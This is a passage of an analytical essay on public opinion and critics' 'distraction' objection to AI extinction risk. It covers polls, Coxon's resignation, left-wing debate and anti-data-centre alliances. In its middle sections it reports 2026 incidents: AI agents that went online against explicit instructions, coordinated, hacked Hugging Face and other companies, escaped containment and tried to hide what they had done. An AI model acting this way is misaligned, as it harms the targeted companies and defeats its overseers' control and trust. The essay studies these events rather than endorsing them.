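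Both figures could describe the same researchers. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance of extinction, 97 of them could still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening. The 3% excludes everyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility but ranks something else first.

Still, the two answers are hard to reconcile if the scientists rank dangers by expected deaths. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from disinformation. A scientist who gives that estimate but worries more about deepfakes may not take her own number literally. She may also be thinking of problems she could do something about, or that could harm someone she knows.

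Neither figure measures the danger well. Someone who has spent ten years improving speech recognition knows a lot about AI but may never have studied how a society collapses. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, gives experts' estimates "where available" and describes the whole subject as deeply uncertain. The scientists' answers are better evidence of opinion within their profession, where extinction is taken seriously but is seldom the main worry.

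### Testing the objection itself

The trends in these polls cannot show whether the distraction claim lowered concern about AI, because nobody knows how concerned people would have been without it. If progress in AI had raised concern by ten points after April 2023 and the distraction claim had lowered it by eleven, concern would have gone from 46% to 45%. The same drop could have happened by chance if neither had any effect.

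In Rethink Priorities' surveys, about 26% of Americans disagreed with the extinction statement, and 36% of a separate group of people who disagreed put other priorities first. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 9% of Americans rejected the statement partly because they put other priorities first. Some of them would have put climate change first even if no campaigner had ever mentioned AI.

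An experiment could separate the effect of the objection from everything else that happened. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed people the warnings, not the objection to them. YouGov came closer in April 2023, when it randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development:

- The first simply asked whether they supported a pause, and 57% did.
- The second added that technology leaders had called for one because they feared "profound risks", and 61% supported it.
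- The third also added that critics thought the leaders' letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and 60% supported it.

Hearing from the critics seems to have made almost no difference to support for a pause. But only about 330 people got each version of the question, so the critics could have lowered support by as much as eight points. The critics in the question also defended AI research, rather than making the distraction claim that bias or climate change deserved the attention more. And people may support a pause to protect their jobs, whatever they think about extinction.

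A direct test would give one group an article like Hanna and Bender's, a second group a climate campaigner's case against the warnings, and a third group something unrelated to AI. All three groups would then say how likely they think extinction from AI is, where AI risk belongs among the world's problems, and how much they trust the people who warn of it. Answers about rank would probably change most, because the objection is most directly about rank. If only those answers changed, the climate campaigner would have succeeded in lowering AI's priority without making anyone think AI was safer.

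## Whether the objection changed as AI became more capable

In 2016 Crawford and Calo complained that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from studying programs that scored defendants and sorted hospital patients. Critics made a similar complaint in the autumn of 2026, soon after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' computers. Over those ten years critics added weapons, data centres and the wealth of AI companies to the harms they thought people were neglecting. Several of the best-known critics still did not believe AI could cause human extinction.

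### Eight versions of the objection

The table compares eight hand-picked texts, which show that somebody made an argument in a given year but not how common the argument was. The October 2026 entry is Democracy Now!'s interview with Timnit Gebru, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

| Text | Neglected harm | Could AI become dangerous to everyone? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
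| Crawford and Calo, 2016 | Unmeasured effects of AI in hospitals, courts, lending and hiring | Not denied | A "social-systems analysis" of AI's effects |
| Gebru, Bender and colleagues, March 2023 | Exploited workers and misplaced trust in chatbots | A "fantasized" apocalypse | Transparency, accountability and fair labour practices |
| Whittaker, May 2023 | Harm to minorities, women, disabled people and insecure workers | Doubtful, and people could unplug the servers | Privacy laws and labour organizing |
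| Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 | Concentrated wealth and power | Perhaps likelier than before, but not urgent | Institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | Damage from existing models | Taken seriously | Rules for existing models |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Data centres and "AI war machines" | Left open | Popular opposition to existing harms |
| Gebru, October 2026 | "Faulty, unreliable systems" | Overblown | Liability under existing laws |
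| Hattiangadi and colleagues, November 2026 | Climate change | A "minuscule" chance | Rapid cuts in emissions |

AI changed much more than these arguments did. In 2016 a program from Google DeepMind beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but could do nothing else. In spring 2023 GPT-4 could write an essay or a short program on almost any subject, though it often made up facts. By 2025 companies were selling agents that could work on a programming task with little help. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) lists OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among the breakthroughs of 2026.

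The later texts are not the least dismissive, which suggests that critics were not adjusting their view of the danger to AI's abilities. Crawford and Calo's 2016 text is among the mildest, probably because nobody was then asking legislators to do anything about extinction, so they could call thought experiments about it valuable without diverting lawmakers' attention from other harms. In 2023 extinction began to compete with those harms for lawmakers' time, and the critics' tone became harsher.

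Part of the objection never depended on what AI can do. In a passage quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argued against waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world". She thought waiting implies that threats to everyone else do not matter until then. No advance in AI could refute that argument, though events can test the separate claim that AI is too crude to be dangerous.

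### From the July attack to the September alarm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but according to Leigh Phillips in *Jacobin*, they got online against explicit instructions, worked together and tried to hide what they had done. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment. Meta then admitted that its models had escaped containment too.

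These disclosures worried members of Congress, but the biggest surge in public attention came in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon said private companies should not be making this decision alone, and that he was leaving the industry.

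Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and wrote that his company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control. The exchange drew another 41 million views after his reply.

Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill people would do so, and few outside his field noticed. His message had hardly changed by 2026, so people must have started listening for some other reason. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points to the attack on Hugging Face and the public's general turn against AI. Anthropic had also grown into a company worth $965 billion. Lambert says that fear sells, and that the year's incidents and breakthroughs made people more receptive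 to warnings that had earlier had little effect.

The chief executives called for a slowdown that weekend, and on 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (PBS News, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

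That outcome fit the critics' argument. Two days later Gebru told Democracy Now! that the executives were marketing their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. The companies' warnings in 2023 had also led to voluntary commitments. Three weeks of talk about the end of humanity had produced no new law binding the executives, whatever they intended.

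### From bias to weapons

In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, Gebru repeated the distraction claim but also named autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval, as a concern. Alex Turner, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind that June, and the journalist Kelsey Piper both replied to her. Piper said the critics' examples had changed from bias to weapons and swarms of AI agents.

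If Piper is right, the critics have implicitly conceded that language models are capable enough to be dangerous. In 2023 Hanna and Bender compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, which are harmless even in large numbers.

But critics added to their examples rather than replacing them, and weapons became more prominent. In August 2026 Gebru was still talking about how AI entrenches bias and inequality, in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Weapons were already a subject in January 2024, when she discussed the technology industry's part in Israel's military campaign in Gaza on a podcast that The Nation (2024) carried under the title *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. Whittaker's protest against Google's military contract came earlier still.

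Critics can also fear a weapon without thinking its software is capable. A drone with bad software may kill a farmer because it mistakes him for a soldier. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, repeats the older claim that debates about doomsday are a distraction, but with a deadlier example. It argues that people in these debates forget that armies already use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight.

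Agent swarms are harder to fit into the critics' account because breaking into another company's computers takes skill, even if OpenAI was careless to let it happen. Anyone who calls such swarms a present harm accepts that AI can do difficult things its makers did not ask for. This is far from accepting that AI could kill everyone, but it removes one reason for thinking the idea absurd.

Gebru thinks little has changed. "So to me it's the same old, same old, basically, with more money," she said in November in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI and whether climate change was not "the existential risk". He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Gebru and Musk were using "existential" in the same two senses that would divide Whittaker and Hinton eight years later.

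Gebru also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying their warnings because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts. She added that they were now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Like some earlier accusations about motive, this one could be made whatever the companies do.

Her demand for liability is more useful. The headline of her October interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026) is a call not to let "out-of-control models" become an excuse for companies. Hattiangadi and colleagues likewise blamed OpenAI for the July attack. A court could order a company to pay for a break-in without deciding whether its agents had "gone rogue", and the prospect of paying would make other companies more careful. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but AI safety advocates still have good reason to support liability.

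### The split on the left

Coxon's post set off an argument among socialists. The British author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said the industry had been playing the same public-relations game for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, an American magazine publisher, wrote that he was still confused about how AI would kill everyone. He asked, "What's the mechanism?" and wondered whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus.

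Seymour and Robinson had different kinds of doubt. Seymour judged the danger by the people who warn of it, so a new incident was unlikely to persuade him. Robinson could reasonably reject a poor answer to his question, but somebody could answer it well, for example by showing how an AI system might order biological materials through people who do not know what the materials are for.

Phillips quoted both men in *Jacobin* and disagreed with them. He admitted that the left had reasons for suspicion. Silicon Valley had made expensive promises about cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's virtual world, and earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes, had failed. But he pointed out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a real wolf comes after the false alarms have led people to stop listening.

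The fable of the boy who cried wolf shows that an alarm can be true even after earlier false ones, but not that the current alarm is true. To argue that it is, Phillips relied on the July incidents, which are good evidence that companies can lose control of today's systems but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone.

He wanted both unions and government regulation to address the problem. He also asked the left not to treat whistleblowers as "tech bros", or manual workers as class traitors. The disagreement appeared within his own magazine. In April, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) had presented a halt to data centres as leverage for democratic control of AI, a reason to oppose them that does not depend on their water use or on extinction. The interview with Sparrow appeared three days after Phillips's article.

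### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September Bernie Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, at the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter, organized the day of speeches. Coxon was due to join them, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026).

Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They agreed on little else. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. A law that needed both men's support would probably be about the power of AI companies, which both attacked.

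NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) mentions guests from outside politics, including clergy, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March, the institute had published 33 principles, which include keeping humans in charge of AI, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable.

In 2023 Margaret Mitchell complained that the institute's priorities suited its supporters and that ignoring active harms was a privilege. Three years later the institute gave bereaved parents a place at its main event. Critics had asked for this kind of attention to present harms, but the institute also had a practical reason, since in the Seismic Foundation's tests concerns about jobs and children mobilized people far more than extinction did.

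### Hunger strikes and data centres

Some AI safety advocates have borrowed their methods from climate protest. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Another activist, Michaël Trazzi, copied him outside Google DeepMind in London. Morgan (2026) reports that Reichstadter had held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022.

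Reichstadter had helped found Stop AI, a group that blocks office doors and wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its founders had met through Pause AI, which does not allow such tactics. Stop AI took its approach from radical environmental groups such as Extinction Rebellion, and some Extinction Rebellion members have been mentoring it.

Stop AI changed its message along with its methods. It once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Under a leader elected in autumn 2025, it began to talk about surveillance, weapons, job losses and AI's use of resources, as well as extinction. The new leader thought that people shut down when they are too frightened. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organizer, told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes but did not want the message "to be all doom". One of the founders resisted the change and later disappeared, and Kaufmyn feared that anxiety about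 catastrophe was the reason he did.

In Britain, Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, announced a group called Pull the Plug, which calls for ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used in their lives. A London march behind a "Pull the plug" banner, pictured in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026), opposed both unregulated AI and data centres, making it one of the clearest cases of a joint protest.

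Opponents in the much larger American campaign against data centres have mostly given other reasons. *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans opposed data centres in August 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a data centre near them, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

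In June more than 520 organizations asked Congress to halt construction of new AI data centres. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and two groups that campaign on economic issues as signatories. The AI Now Institute, which works on the power of AI companies, has run workshops with environmental and civil-rights groups for towns that have paused construction. On this evidence, AI ethics advocates have found it easier than AI safety advocates to work with the data-centre campaign.

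During New York's Climate Week that September, activists planned a rally outside OpenAI's offices. The schedule for the *Unplug AI Week of Action* lists the reasons as electricity bills, pollution, lost jobs, the climate and OpenAI's support for "authoritarian leaders". Losing control of AI was not among them, although the news had covered it heavily for two weeks. The organizers may have thought the fear unfounded, or thought that electricity bills would bring more people to the rally.

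AI still competes with climate campaigns for attention, but it now also helps them recruit. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes a movement gaining momentum from local fights against data centres while climate policy stalls. A campaigner who worried in 2023 that AI would take people's attention can now use anger about AI to bring them to a meeting about gas plants.

### Capability, incidents or a common opponent

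AI's growing abilities are the simplest explanation for these changes but can be only part of the explanation. AI improved enormously between April 2023 and April 2026, while the share of Americans concerned about extinction barely changed. Critics in late 2026 also accepted the danger no more readily than critics in 2023. Capability mattered mainly because it made new events possible, such as the 2026 agents' attack on Hugging Face, which GPT-4 could not have carried out.

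The incidents explain the alarm in September better, but not on their own. Attention surged weeks after the July attack, following Coxon's resignation, and a story about a young man giving up his career is easier to follow than one about a security test. Phillips says the incidents prompted Coxon to resign, so they may have contributed to the alarm partly through his resignation.

The alliances predate both the July attack and Coxon, so neither can explain them. Stop AI had widened its message by February, the Future of Life Institute published its principles in March, and Sanders proposed his halt to data centres the same month. Shared opposition to the companies is a better explanation. People who disagree about extinction can still march together because they agree that a few executives should not decide everyone's future.

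People can join an alliance of this kind without changing their minds about extinction, and many critics have not changed theirs. Bender was still making the distraction claim in May 2026, Seymour dismissed the danger in September, Gebru in October and November, and Hattiangadi and colleagues in November. Critics who quietly dropped the claim would be harder to find, because few people publish an article to say they no longer object.

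The critics were partly justified in keeping their position. They had always said that AI companies were careless, and the July attack was what they would expect from careless companies, so it gave them little reason to change their minds. But those who had also said that the technology was feeble should have been surprised by how much the agents could do and changed that part of their view.

Some campaigners dismiss AI as hype while also warning that it is dangerous. Down With Data Centers, which is organizing protests around the world for January 2027, tells people to "Stop the AI hype!" but also warns that companies are developing agents to destroy millions of jobs and to automate killing. The two complaints do not strictly contradict each other, because an employer can replace workers with software that does the job worse. But the more damage campaigners expect AI to do, the harder it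 becomes for them to dismiss other people's fears of it as hype.
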